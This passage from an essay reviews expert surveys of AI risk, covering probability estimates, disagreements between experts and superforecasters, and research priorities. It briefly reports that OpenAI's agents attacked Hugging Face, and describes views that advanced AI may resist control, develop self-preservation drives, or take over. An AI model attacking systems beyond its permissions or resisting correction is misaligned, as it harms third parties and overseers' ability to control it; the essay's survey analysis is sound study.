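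It would also be wrong to combine the 18 probabilities as though the risks were separate, because the categories overlap and one disaster could set off another. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If each risk had a 10% chance, treating them as independent would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the overall probability, and they warn readers not to infer it.

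A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), shows how much experts' estimates depend on the severity of the harm. A panel of AI experts answered its questions between 19 May and 10 June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population, the figure for 2050 was 1% if AI progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid.

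The panel was also less pessimistic than the Delphi experts. It thought that if the smaller kind of event happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying this by 62% gives roughly 15% for *any* AI-driven event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Some of the gap may come from harms to democracy and privacy, which only the Delphi study counted. Differences between the two groups of respondents probably explain some of the rest.

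### Who answers

Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and asked them to rate only the risks in their own areas. People who specialize in a risk probably thought it was important before they chose to study it, but they also know more about it than others do. Selecting them therefore brings in both bias and knowledge, and a survey can't easily separate the two.

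The safety leaders put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at anywhere from 5% to 95%, with a median five times that of the AI Impacts respondents. Some people who commented on the poll objected that the guest list favoured one school of thought, and that the organisers had recommended essays on some of the same topics before the event. The results are a useful record of what this group believes, but a high median is unsurprising among people who chose to work on preventing existential disasters.

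Superforecasters, people with a good record in forecasting contests, tend to give much lower estimates than AI experts. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 88 superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. Superforecasters have shown skill on questions that resolve within a few years, and AI experts know the technology better, but neither group has a record on questions about extinction.

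*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 people how much they agreed with nine statements. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, but some respondents received the survey in other ways.

The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation.

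The clusters' views overlap. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. It is reasonable to hold both views if you think the danger is real but exaggerated in headlines.

Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of *instrumental convergence* (the idea that power and survival help with almost any goal), or knew only the name. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research.

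The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field gave participants short texts to read, including some that argued AI was dangerous, their opinions barely changed. A few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the result isn't evidence that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments.

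### How quickly the answers age

Researchers' expectations can change a lot in a year. AI Impacts respondents in 2022 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2060, while respondents in 2023 gave the same chance for 2047.

Some of their forecasts already look badly wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a famous open problem. Three years later, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If researchers can be so wrong about their own technology's progress, their estimates of how it will affect humanity are best treated as rough. The mistake doesn't show whether those estimates are too high or too low, because faster progress could bring both the dangers and the tools for dealing with them sooner.

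All the surveys described here also ended before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so they don't show whether the break-ins made researchers more worried about losing control of AI or more confident that people would notice in time.

### Which kind of priority the answers support

The Delphi study comes closest to measuring the largest expected loss, because experts rated both the likelihood and the severity of many AI risks. No risk stood clearly above the others. The top five scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5, and they included false information, the concentration of power, competition between developers, weapons and dangerous capabilities. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have received if they had chosen at random.

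The extinction estimates from AI Impacts and the safety leaders supply one premise of the expected-loss argument, that there is a real chance of something close to extinction. They don't show how that loss compares with AI's other harms or its benefits. The London survey measured worry, which mixes likelihood, severity and how soon people expect the harm, so it doesn't directly support or undermine any of the four senses of "dominant".

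AI Impacts asked a question more relevant to how best to spend additional money. In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it currently did, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined safety research as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so people worried about bias or misinformation could agree too.

AI Impacts also asked about the alignment problem, which it described in the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the danger that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A majority, 54%, called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. They may have thought it was too early for useful work, or that the problem was too hard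 for extra effort to achieve much. Despite the support for safety research, more respondents chose a faster pace of progress (39%) than a slower one (35%) when asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

The safety leaders drew a similar distinction, although they thought the danger much greater. On average they leaned slightly towards spending less of their community's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, but those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. They agreed much more widely about the danger that people would use AI to seize power, for which 43 of the 59 wanted more resources. When they chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more investment, technical safety research came tenth out of 14, behind policy and advocacy. This doesn't prove that technical research has stopped being useful,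 because the question was about additional resources, and someone can consider a field essential but think that another needs those resources more.

The Delphi study can't show how to spend that euro, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which precautions would work or what they would cost. The experts expected precautions to reduce the highest risks by the most percentage points, but a risk that starts at 21% can fall further than one that starts at 10%.

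None of these surveys covered whether AI's benefits can last without safety, or whether distrust is the main reason people don't use AI. A hospital manager who recently decided against buying an AI system could probably answer the second question better than an AI researcher could.
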